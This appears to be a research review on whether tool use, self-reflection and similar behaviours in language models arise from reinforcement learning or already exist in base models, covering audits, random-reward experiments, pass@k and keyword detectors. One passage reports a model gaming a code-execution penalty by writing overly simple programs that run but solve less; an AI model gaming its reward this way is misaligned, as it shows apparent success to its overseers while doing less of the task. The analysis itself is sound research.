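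This is one comparison with a modest gap, but it suggests how the argument can fail for falling curves. If a model uses a tool badly at the start of training, attempts with calls do worse than attempts without them. Training then suppresses the calls, and the model never gets the practice that would have made them useful. The fall shows that calls didn't help the model as it was using them at the time, but they might still have helped a model that had learned to use them well.

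In CUA-GYM, the outside pressure came from a fixed step budget for each task. A rollout that ran out of steps before finishing scored lower than one that finished. Wang and colleagues attribute the denser turns to this pressure. Their two headline figures, for calls per turn and for shortening, largely describe one change. If a model makes the same number of calls as before but packs 1.4 into each turn, it needs 29% fewer turns, and at 1.9 calls per turn it needs 47% fewer. The reported shortening of 33–45% falls within this range, so the model was probably performing about as many clicks and keystrokes as before, in fewer turns.

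This is still the best case for emergence among the four main curves. The reward gave no credit for multiple calls, and the fine-tuned starting model made about one call per turn, so the demonstrations (3,578 successful rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.6) apparently hadn't taught it to group them. Wang and colleagues also found that the model grouped calls selectively. It sent predictable sequences together, such as opening the File menu, choosing Export and selecting PDF, but left out actions whose results depended on a network response or an unexpected dialog.

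They support the pattern by inspecting rollouts, though, and don't report the share of grouped turns that contained an unpredictable action. They also attribute the gain purely to reinforcement learning, which understates the role of the budget they set. The remaining interpretation is that the model learned to save turns in a way it wasn't taught because turns were scarce. If so, training with a much larger budget should weaken the habit.

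### Fewer database calls

The fall in SQL calls is harder to interpret. The reward depended only on whether the query was right, and the cap of five turns can't by itself explain a decline. Jiang and colleagues suggest that most of the queries were simple enough not to need the database, and that the model gradually memorized the results it expected, so it had less need to verify queries by running them.

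A model that recognizes an easy query has shown good judgement and should do equally well on an unfamiliar database. A model that has memorized results from the training databases would be unreliable on a new one, or on an old one whose contents had changed. A third possibility is that the model stops running queries because it is usually right without them, and so loses the habit that would have caught its remaining mistakes.

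Average calls can't distinguish these possibilities, because both can produce the same curve. Suppose a model makes two calls on each of 80 easy and 20 hard questions before training, and averages 0.4 calls per question afterwards. It may have stopped making calls on easy questions while still making two on every hard one, which would be excellent judgement. Or it may have cut calls to an average of 0.4 on easy and hard questions alike, which looks more like it has stopped checking when it should.

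High accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because a few lost corrections would barely change an average dominated by easy questions. Jiang and colleagues could separate the explanations by plotting calls by difficulty and by changing the contents of a database to see whether the model detected the change. They could also run the queries the model didn't execute and count the errors a call would have exposed. Until then, the curve shows only that the model came to make fewer calls when rewarded for correct queries, and memorization remains a conjecture.

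A change in the mix of questions could produce a similar curve even if the model's behavior on each question stayed the same. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same AIME problems at every checkpoint, but it can affect counts taken from training batches, particularly when the algorithm selects problems. In their most successful run, Xu and Wang discarded 60.7% of the groups because the model's attempts were all correct or all wrong. As a model improves, easy problems drop out of the remaining groups and harder ones enter. Calls counted only in those groups might rise just because the questions had become harder.

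### Pass rates and correct answers

Two of the papers report the code pass rate separately for responses with correct and incorrect final answers. Li and colleagues found that the rate was higher in correct responses. Feng and colleagues looked only at the last program in each response. It ran nearly 100% of the time in correct responses, while its pass rate in incorrect ones declined over training. They suggest that whether code runs affects the reasoning and the result.

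Correct responses may contain a program that ran more often than incorrect ones because running code helps, but differences in problem difficulty alone could produce the same gap. Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. On the easy problems, 90% of programs run and 90% of answers are right. On the hard ones, 50% of programs run and 20% of answers are right. Suppose also that, within each set, whether a program runs has no effect on whether the answer is right. Then 91 of the 110 correct responses (82.7%) contain a program that ran, compared with 49 of the 90 incorrect ones (54.4%). The gap is 28.3 percentage points, even though running code has no effect on the answer in this example.

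The decline in the pass rate among incorrect responses could have a similar cause. If training in this example raised accuracy on easy problems to 100% and changed nothing else, all the remaining incorrect responses would be to hard problems. The pass rate among incorrect responses would fall from 54% to 50%, even though the model's code was no worse than before.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing the causal claim when they added the 0.5 penalty for code that failed to run. If code that runs led to right answers, the penalty should have raised accuracy, but it didn't. They suspect that it led the model to write overly simple programs, which run reliably but solve less of the problem. Assuming the penalty did raise the share of programs that ran, a model can improve on that measure without getting better at solving the problems.

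## The case that the behaviour was there before training

ToRL's base model wrote code in 40% of its responses before reinforcement learning began. Some researchers suspect that models learn most "emergent" behaviors in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning makes these behaviors more frequent because they sometimes accompany a right answer. They test this by checking whether the starting model already shows the behavior.

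### Reflection in base models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) published such an audit, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, within weeks of DeepSeek's report. They gave 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, to base models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama families. They sampled eight responses to each question at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 40,000 responses per model. (A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often.) They then searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", but left out "wait" because it often appeared without real reflection.

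Models from three of the four families used such phrases before any reinforcement learning, and used them more often at higher temperatures. Only Llama-3.1-8B used none. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B already corrected itself when Liu and colleagues gave it a question that another team had used to illustrate the "aha moment" in its trained model.

None of these was the model DeepSeek had started from. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, published in March, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's own prompt. This time they looked for reflection with both a short list of keywords and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, because each method alone produced false positives. They found it in the responses to a fair number of the questions. In one response, about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking.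 Let's try again," which is at least as good an "aha moment" as the one DeepSeek published.

This largely establishes that reconsidering an answer was not new in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although the audit doesn't show that the base model did it as skillfully. Training made the behavior more common, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but their figures don't show by how much. They counted a question as reflective if at least one of eight responses contained reflection, so a model that reflects in 5% of its responses would score about 34%. Correct responses were also about eight times as long after training, which gave both detectors more text to search.

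### The effect of the template

A base model continues text, so researchers wrap each question in a template, a fixed prompt that signals that an answer should follow. The choice of template can hide most of a model's ability. On the 500 test problems in MATH-500, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% with DeepSeek's template, 50.6% with Qwen's own template and 69.0% with no template. They suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers.

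A poor prompt template makes the gains from training look larger. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five benchmarks with DeepSeek's template and 33.1% without one. Reinforcement learning raised both scores to roughly 40%, provided the training questions were varied enough, so the measured gain was about 32 points with the template and about 7 without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template had destroyed an ability that training then rebuilt.

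Prompts for tool use may well have a similar effect. If a model has seen a lot of Python in pretraining but has never seen the tags a particular system requires, it will rarely make valid calls at first. Part of any later rise in the call rate would then come from the model getting used to the tags.

### Superficial self-reflection

In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues also examined whether reflection improved the base models' answers. They sorted examples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B into four kinds: reflection that confirmed a correct answer, reflection that corrected a wrong one, reflection that introduced a mistake into a correct answer, and repetitive reflection that never reached a valid answer. In an example of the third kind, the model had found x = 12 and then added a false solution, x = 4. They call reflection *superficial* when it doesn't lead to a better solution. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,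 most reflective phrases occurred in responses that ended in a wrong answer, although this could be because the model reflects more on hard questions.

Liu and colleagues describe training as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on the Countdown task, with a reward of 0.1 for a properly formatted wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. Until step 88, the model mainly learned to finish and format its answers, so its responses became shorter. It then increased its reward by trying more combinations of numbers, and its responses grew longer again. Other teams had presented this dip and surge in length as the "aha moment", but Liu and colleagues attribute it to the two parts of the reward. If they are right, the model already retried before training, but its ability to retry successfully may have been partly new.

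GRPO itself can also lengthen responses. It divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens, so each token in a 4,000-token wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. Growing length is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to reflect.

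For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the researchers took questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and, for each question, compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Unlike the count for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this comparison holds the difficulty of the question fixed. But the model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly, which would hide a benefit. The result shows that counting reflective responses is a bad way to measure reasoning ability, but leaves open how often reflection corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong.

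### When a search finds nothing

Finding a behavior in the base model refutes a claim that it is new. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the behavior may be present but rare.

Suppose a team samples 500 responses from the starting model and finds no example of the behaviour. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.6%, so any higher rate would produce an empty sample less than one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for any large sample of n responses this limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

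The table compares this limit with the size of a training step in ToRL, which used 2,048 rollouts.

| Responses searched without a sighting | Highest rate still plausible | Examples expected in one ToRL step at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 1.2 |
| 40,000 | 0.0075% | 0.15 |

A team could therefore find nothing in 500 responses, start training, and have a dozen examples in the first batch for GRPO to reinforce. To show that the model could not produce a behavior before training, it would need to search at least as many rollouts as training generated before the behavior began to spread.

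An audit can easily miss a rare behavior. If the behavior appears in 0.1% of samples, the formula given earlier for single excerpts gives a 39% chance of finding at least one example in 500 samples and a 95% chance in 3,000. Two careful teams that each audit the same model with 500 samples could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions.

These figures assume that the samples are independent and that the detector misses nothing. If the detector catches only half of the true cases, the plausible rate doubles. The pilot study found no reflective phrases in 40,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, which by the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 13,000. A month later, the same researchers reported that Llama models frequently used "think again". They had changed their keyword list in between, so the earlier zero may have been due more to the search than to the model.

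### Problems the base model can already solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied repeated sampling to correct answers. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k responses is correct. For a problem with success rate p, the expected value is again 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows which problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

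Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

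Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves an average of 96% of the problems at least once, while the trained model solves only 50% because it never solves the second problem.

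Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning could inflate these results. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base model answered 25 of these questions correctly, and it gave at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They also tested a distilled model, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions. It outperformed its base at every k, which supports their case by showing that pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

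A correct answer from the base model still doesn't show that it reached the answer in the same way as the trained model. To compare their responses, Yue and colleagues used *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under a given model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's responses were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. But they tested only two problems, and a short, unusual passage, such as a decision to check a result with code, can have little effect on an average. If ten tokens in a response of 1,000 each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, they raise the perplexity by only about 7% compared with ten tokens that were certain.

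The experiments also involved no tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that training may have failed to expand the range of problems the models could solve partly because the models didn't interact with an environment over several turns, so they don't assume that the result applies to agents. Even for reasoning without tools, the result is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can expand this range when it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks.

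Researchers could adapt pass@k to behaviors by measuring the share of problems on which the starting model shows the behavior at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic.

### From 0.1% to 50%

People usually ask a model once. If it repairs its code in 0.1% of rollouts, they would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of seeing one repair, and would then have to recognize the attempt that worked. At a 50% rate, one attempt gives the same chance. Defenders of reinforcement learning can therefore accept every pass@k curve and still say that training did something valuable. Yue and colleagues agree that training makes models much more likely to produce a correct response, and dispute only that it gives them new ways of reasoning.

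A large enough rise in the frequency of existing behaviours can also make new tasks achievable. Suppose a task requires three repairs, and the starting model has an independent 0.1% chance of making each one. It completes the task once in a billion attempts, too rarely for any realistic audit to find an example. After training raises each probability to 50%, it succeeds in one attempt out of eight. The completed task is new in practice, even though the model could already make each repair. This matters more for tool use than for single answers, because an agent may need dozens of calls to work in sequence.

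### Controls for a claim of creation

A rising curve could come from the prompt, the training problems, the mechanics of the algorithm or the peculiarities of one model. Researchers who say training created a behavior need a control for each of these.

The first control is to run the starting model with the same prompt, tools and sampling settings, as in Liu and colleagues' audit. Other prompts are also worth trying, because the standard one may suppress the behavior. One research team reports, on a web page about its work (*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*), that a task-irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training.

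Supervised training on the same problems tests whether the model needed reinforcement learning or only more training. A team could collect the starting model's own correct solutions and fine-tune the model on them. If the behavior becomes as common as it did under reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning added little. Solutions written by a stronger model would not give the same test, because they may demonstrate the behavior and the model could learn it from them.

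A third control keeps reinforcement learning but makes the reward uninformative. Repeating the experiment on a second model family then shows whether the result depends on one developer's pretraining data. Researchers have learned the most about both methods from a series of experiments with random rewards.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

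The model also often wrote a Python program in the middle of its reasoning and, with no interpreter to run it, made up the output. Shao and colleagues call this *code reasoning*. It appeared in 65% of responses before training and in as many as 95.6% under random rewards. Since those rewards contained no information about which responses were right, they can't have taught the model that code was useful. The behavior would still look emergent to anyone who saw only the training curve.

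Before training, Qwen2.5-Math got 60.9% of answers right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. (Shao and colleagues also give 35.0% for the second figure, but 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Shao and colleagues tested the link by making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, from 41.6% to 22.2%, and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Researchers who studied only Qwen2.5-Math could easily have concluded that reasoning in code helps language models in general.

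Correct rewards also raised the share of code at first, but the share then gradually fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. The random-reward run shows that the early rise needed no feedback about correctness, while the later decline may reflect something the model learned from that feedback. The same control could help show whether feedback about correctness was needed for the increase in ToRL's call rate, which doubled from a high starting point.

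Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. Random rewards raise a response's probability as often as they lower it, so the effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token with a probability of 1% gets no further push beyond 1.2%, but a token with a probability of 90% can't reach its limit, which would be 108%. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and habits that are already strong get stronger. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the joint rise in code and accuracy disappeared, although runs with other seeds drifted up or down by chance.

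The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations for why random rewards can improve a model, and considers the question open. The first is contamination, where the model has already seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In line with this explanation, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The second explanation is that strong models benefit because most of their responses are already correct, and that clipping is too weak to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

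Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since complicated all of these accounts in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested OLMo-2, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't easily explain the results. They compared a checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding more selective, task-focused text. They trained both on exactly the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6.

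The difference must come from the checkpoints, since everything else was identical. Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards almost never helped models outside the Qwen family, but Mao and colleagues show that random rewards can help such models if they have reached the right stage. A single random-reward run is a poor control, though, because outcomes varied widely. One run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, far above the average gain.

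Mao and colleagues also show that a starting model's score can understate how close it is to a behavior. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best training runs with a reward for correct answers. An audit that only sampled and scored the checkpoints' responses would not have distinguished them.

If a behavior spreads when a model is trained with random rewards, the model didn't need feedback about correctness to adopt it. If the behavior doesn't spread, it may still have been present at a low rate before training, because an informative reward can amplify a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts and a random reward probably won't. Researchers therefore also need the audit of the starting model before they can claim that training created the behavior.

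### A behavior that training created

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could trace a behavior to training because they had planted its cause. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a web search tool and a Python interpreter, and trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the final answer. Before training, they added a cue to every factual question, such as the label "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]". The label did not indicate whether a search was needed, but during training it appeared only on questions where searching tended to help.

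They then presented mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often the model searched. Searching does not help with such problems, so any difference is due to the cue. The table gives the increase in the search rate, in percentage points, for three cues. The mathematics problems used in training came from DeepMath, and GSM8K was not used in training.

| Cue | Test problems | Untrained model | Trained without cues | Trained with the cue |
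| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web index label | GSM8K | +0.1 | +1.4 | +39.2 |
| Web index label | DeepMath | −0.2 | −0.3 | +19.9 |
| "[REFERENCE]" tag | GSM8K | +0.2 | +1.4 | +20.1 |
| "[REFERENCE]" tag | DeepMath | 0.0 | +1.0 | +7.7 |
| Instruction on answer format | GSM8K | +0.4 | +1.8 | +9.5 |
| Instruction on answer format | DeepMath | −0.2 | +1.5 | +21.7 |

The first two columns of results are controls that most reports of emergence lack. The untrained model hardly reacted to the cues, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the searches. The model trained without cues hardly reacted either, so reinforcement learning in general doesn't explain them. The remaining explanation is the pairing of cue and search during training.

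The untrained model did search on mathematics problems in up to 0.4% of cases, and a large enough sample would have included a search on a problem with a cue. But the new behavior is searching *because of* the cue, which no single trace can show. Detecting it requires comparing the search rates with and without the cue, and in the untrained model the difference was close to zero. Rare examples in a base model, which seriously weaken claims about reflection, would therefore not count against this kind of claim.

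The behavior also did not improve accuracy. With the web index label, the trained model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems instead of 0.9%, and its accuracy was 83.0% instead of 84.4%. An evaluation that recorded only final answers would have shown only the 1.4-point drop in accuracy. The instruction on answer format lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% without it to 81.6% with it.

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding programming cues such as "[CODE]" to the mathematics problems and then testing whether these cues led to needless Python calls on factual questions. They found little effect beyond what the controls showed. The model may never have learned the mathematics task properly, since its validation accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50% over training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Another possible reason is that programming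 cues are weaker.

They swapped the cues to separate these explanations. Adding programming cues to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Adding search cues to the mathematics problems didn't meaningfully raise needless Python calls. A strong effect apparently required both a tool the model had learned to use well and a cue whose meaning matched that tool.

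This result partly supports the view that pretraining supplies the material. The text the model learned from presumably connects a label containing "WEB_INDEX" with searching, but not a Python header. Training seems to have turned an existing association into a habit, and was much less successful at creating a habit where there was no association. But the untrained model didn't act on the association, so it is reasonable to say that training created the behavior.

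The effect depended on a strong correlation. In the main experiment, the cue appeared only with factual questions. Yang and colleagues weakened this pairing for the cue about answer format and measured the increase in searches on DeepMath again. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% of the cued examples were search questions, and zero when 70% were. The researchers suggest there may be a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because there was only one run at each level.

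They could also remove the habit by penalizing it. A judge model, GPT-5 Nano, labeled each tool call as necessary or not, and the model being trained lost 0.5 in reward for each unnecessary one. Needless searches fell almost to zero, and accuracy didn't drop. But they had instructed the judge to treat double-checking as unnecessary. Applying the same penalty to a model like ToRL's would discourage the cross-checks that Li and colleagues present as a sign of reflection.

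The synthetic design makes the cause unusually clear, but it limits how far the result generalises. Real training data rarely has a label attached to every question of one type and no others. Yang and colleagues also used only one model, 1,000 examples and 30 training steps, with one seed per run. The increase appeared with all three search cues and on both sets of problems, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but its size could be quite different in another. Testing a second model family would be especially useful, because Qwen models, which they used, have responded unusually to other kinds of training.

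## Finding behaviours with keywords and rules

The simplest detector searches each trace for phrases that usually accompany a behavior. It can process millions of rollouts with little compute and gives the same result every time, so it is popular in work on reflection. But its error rate can change as a model trains, which can be mistaken for a change in the model's behavior.

### Building a keyword detector

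The researcher first chooses the phrases to search for. Liu and colleagues published the 15 terms they used to audit DeepSeek's base model. Most are verbs that start with "re": "rethink", "recheck", "reassess", "reconsider", "reanalyze", and two or three spellings each of "reexamine" and "reevaluate". The others are "check again", "think again", "verify again", "double-check" and "go over the steps".

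Researchers next choose how closely the text must match the search term. A plain search for "reconsider" also finds "reconsidering", but a search for "re-evaluate" misses "re-evaluating", and one for "double-check" misses "double check". Researchers can cover such variants with a *regular expression*, a pattern that stands for a set of strings. For example, `re-?evaluat(e|es|ed|ing|ion)` makes the hyphen optional and allows five endings, so it matches ten spellings. A pattern can also require a whole word, so that "wait" doesn't match "await".

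Finally, the researcher decides what to count. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, marked a whole response as reflective if it contained any of 17 terms. *ReflCtrl* (2025) split each trace at blank lines and labelled each piece separately. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted occurrences of "wait" per 1,000 tokens.

The choice of keywords can decide the result. Liu and colleagues left out "wait", while Zhu and colleagues included it and found that "wait" made up 97.2% of the reflections they detected in one model.

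### False hits and silent corrections

The table shows the results of two detectors on six short passages. The first comes from a response that Liu and colleagues published as a false hit, and the second from one that Zhu and colleagues published. The other four are invented, and the last of these comes from the trace at the start of this report.

| Passage | 15-term list | "Wait" | Is the model reconsidering? |
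| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "If not, increase k and check again." | Hit | No hit | No, it is describing a search procedure |
| "Wait, division by zero?" | No hit | Hit | Yes |
| "Passengers wait 12 minutes on average." | No hit | Hit | No, this is part of the problem |
| "The task says to double-check the result with code." | Hit | No hit | No, it is repeating the prompt |
| "Connection lost. Wait 30 seconds, then check again." | Hit | Hit | No, the tool wrote this |
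| "The program gives 2,418, which does not match. I counted the multiples of 15 twice." | No hit | No hit | Yes |

Researchers can remove false hits from tool output by searching only the text the model wrote. This matters particularly for words such as "error", which is on DeepSeek's list and also appears in many interpreter messages. False hits from phrases copied from the prompt are harder to remove because the model did write them.

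The last passage is a silent correction, in which the model fixes a mistake without using a listed phrase. A longer list would catch more of these, but it would usually produce more false hits too. *SRPO* (2025), for example, counts "but" and "maybe" as signs of hesitation, although both are common in text that expresses none. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes more frequent use of the word "python" as a sign that the model verified its results with code more often, but a program that calculates an answer for the first time would contain the same word.

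A keyword list that works for one model may also fail for another. Liu and colleagues found "re-evaluate" and "verify again" in the Qwen2.5 family but not in the DeepSeek family. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, even though it had been fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Instead, it opened sentences with "but" 98.3 times per 1,000 tokens.

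Even a single model can change how it writes a word during training. Kou and colleagues followed OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, through reinforcement learning. The rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, while the share followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. A detector that searched for "wait" with the comma would have found about 4.4 matches per 1,000 tokens before training and 4.7 after, missing nearly all of the increase. Doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" also became more common, and a simple count records each as two events.

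However, "wait" and similar phrases can help identify errors. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labeled the comments that three reasoning models made on their own earlier steps. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the comment was positive, 66.2% when it was uncertain, and 45.6% when it was negative, so a negative comment is not a reliable sign of an error.

### How a detector can create a false trend

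A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it marks. Its *specificity* is the share of traces without the behavior that it correctly leaves unmarked. Together with the true rate, they determine the rate that a researcher observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a model corrects itself in 5% of its traces throughout training, and the detector's sensitivity stays at 0.9. At an early checkpoint, the detector's specificity is 0.95. Out of 1,000 traces, it marks 45 of the 50 true cases and about 48 of the other 950, so the observed rate is about 9%. By a late checkpoint, the model has started writing "let me check again" as a transition between steps, and specificity has fallen to 0.80. The detector still marks 45 true cases but now also marks 190 false ones, so the observed rate rises to 23.5% even though the true rate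 is still 5%.

Researchers who know the detector's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

At the late checkpoint this gives (0.235 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 5%. But if the researchers measured specificity only at the early checkpoint and used 0.95 for both, they would get about 22% and report a fourfold rise that didn't happen, even though they had corrected for errors.

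Kou and colleagues measured how the meaning of "wait" changed in OLMo-3. They wrote two versions of the opening steps of a solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and had each checkpoint continue from both. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences in 47.1% of continuations from the version with the error and 19.9% of those from the correct version. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%.

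After training, "wait" was a better signal of mistakes, because the gap between the two rates widened. The usual measure of this, *d′*, converts each rate to a position on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29. But the model also wrote "wait" more often when nothing was wrong, which would distort an estimate of how often it makes mistakes based on the word. If the true rate were 5% at both checkpoints, "wait" would follow 21% of steps before training and 28% after, by the formula above, and mistakes would seem to have become more common.

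### The effect of length

A detector that marks a trace after a single hit is more likely to mark longer traces. If each token has a 0.0005 chance of starting a hit, then by the formula given earlier for single excerpts, the chance of at least one hit is about 22% in a trace of 500 tokens and 63% in one of 2,000. Zhu and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,784 tokens, and at that length a hit would be almost certain.

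Longer traces can also cause the fall in specificity described above, even if the model picks up no new verbal habits. If a keyword list gives one false hit per 10,000 tokens, specificity is about 95% for traces of 500 tokens and 80% for traces of 2,200.

The same problem affects total counts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a gradual increase in reflective words during training, but the model's responses also became several times longer. If DeepSeek counted the words without adjusting for length, the longer responses could account for much of the increase.

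*Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) uses a one-hit rule to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. It finds fewer reflective responses afterwards and suggests that the fine-tuned model has less need to revise its work. If fine-tuning also shortened the responses, that alone would explain part of the drop.

The number of reflective phrases does not always depend on response length. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the total did not rise and fall with length. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of length in each run.

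### Rates, windows and hand-labeled samples

Researchers usually correct for trace length by reporting hits per 1,000 tokens, but this suits some behaviors better than others. If a model checks its final answer once per trace, its rate falls as its traces get longer, even though it checks just as reliably. A few repetitive responses can also dominate the rate. When Kou and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, the trained OLMo-3 model's use of "wait" rose from about 12 to 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. Some of those responses were probably stuck in loops. Also reporting the share of traces with at least one hit would make such cases easier to spot.

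Researchers can also compare windows of equal length from the same position in each trace, such as the first 500 tokens or the 200 tokens before the final answer. In the example above, 22% of traces at each checkpoint would have a hit in the first 500 tokens, whatever their total length. The window has to suit the behavior. Models tend to check an answer near the end of a trace, so an early window would miss many of these checks. The two sentences that Kou and colleagues searched after an inserted error are a particularly good window, because the model has the same opportunity to correct the error in every continuation.

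Neither remedy helps if a phrase changes meaning, so researchers also need to label some traces by hand, from both early and late checkpoints. Labelers shouldn't know which checkpoint a trace came from. They should read traces both with and without hits, because reading only those with hits can't show how many cases the detector missed.

These samples have to be fairly large when the behavior is rare. Suppose researchers label 200 traces without the behavior and find that the detector wrongly marked 10 of them. The estimated specificity is 95%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. With an observed rate of 9.25% and a sensitivity of 0.9, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 7.2%. A rise from 5% to 7% would be undetectable, even if the detector had searched many millions of traces.

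### Rules over tool logs

Tool calls give researchers better evidence than the model's wording. The system that runs the tools can record the name, arguments and result of every call, so a rule can check what the model did regardless of how the model describes it. A simple rule for detecting code repair would require a failed program followed by a changed version that runs successfully. The `NameError` trace in ReTool would match this rule even if the model hadn't written "Oops".

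Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, define such rules for ToolPulse, a program that monitors a coding agent during bug fixing and sends the agent a reminder when it triggers a rule. The agents weren't being trained, but the same rules would work on logs from any checkpoint. The table shows how often agents triggered each rule in 1,080 rollouts. For three rules, a judge model classified each trigger as valid or invalid based on the surrounding steps.

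| Rule | What the log must show | Triggers | Judged valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calling Repetition | Three calls in a row with the same tool and the same arguments | 164 | Not judged |
| Blind Command | An edit to a file that the agent has not yet viewed | 86 | Not judged |
| Failure Inertia | The same tool failing twice with the same error, and no change to the program or its environment in between | 154 | 110 (71%) |
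| Functional Cycle | The same sequence of actions, such as searching, editing and testing, three times in a row | 48 | 29 (60%) |
| Strategic Fixation | Three consecutive stretches of very similar activity, judged by features such as the tool, the length of its output and whether it failed | 1,841 | 1,134 (62%) |

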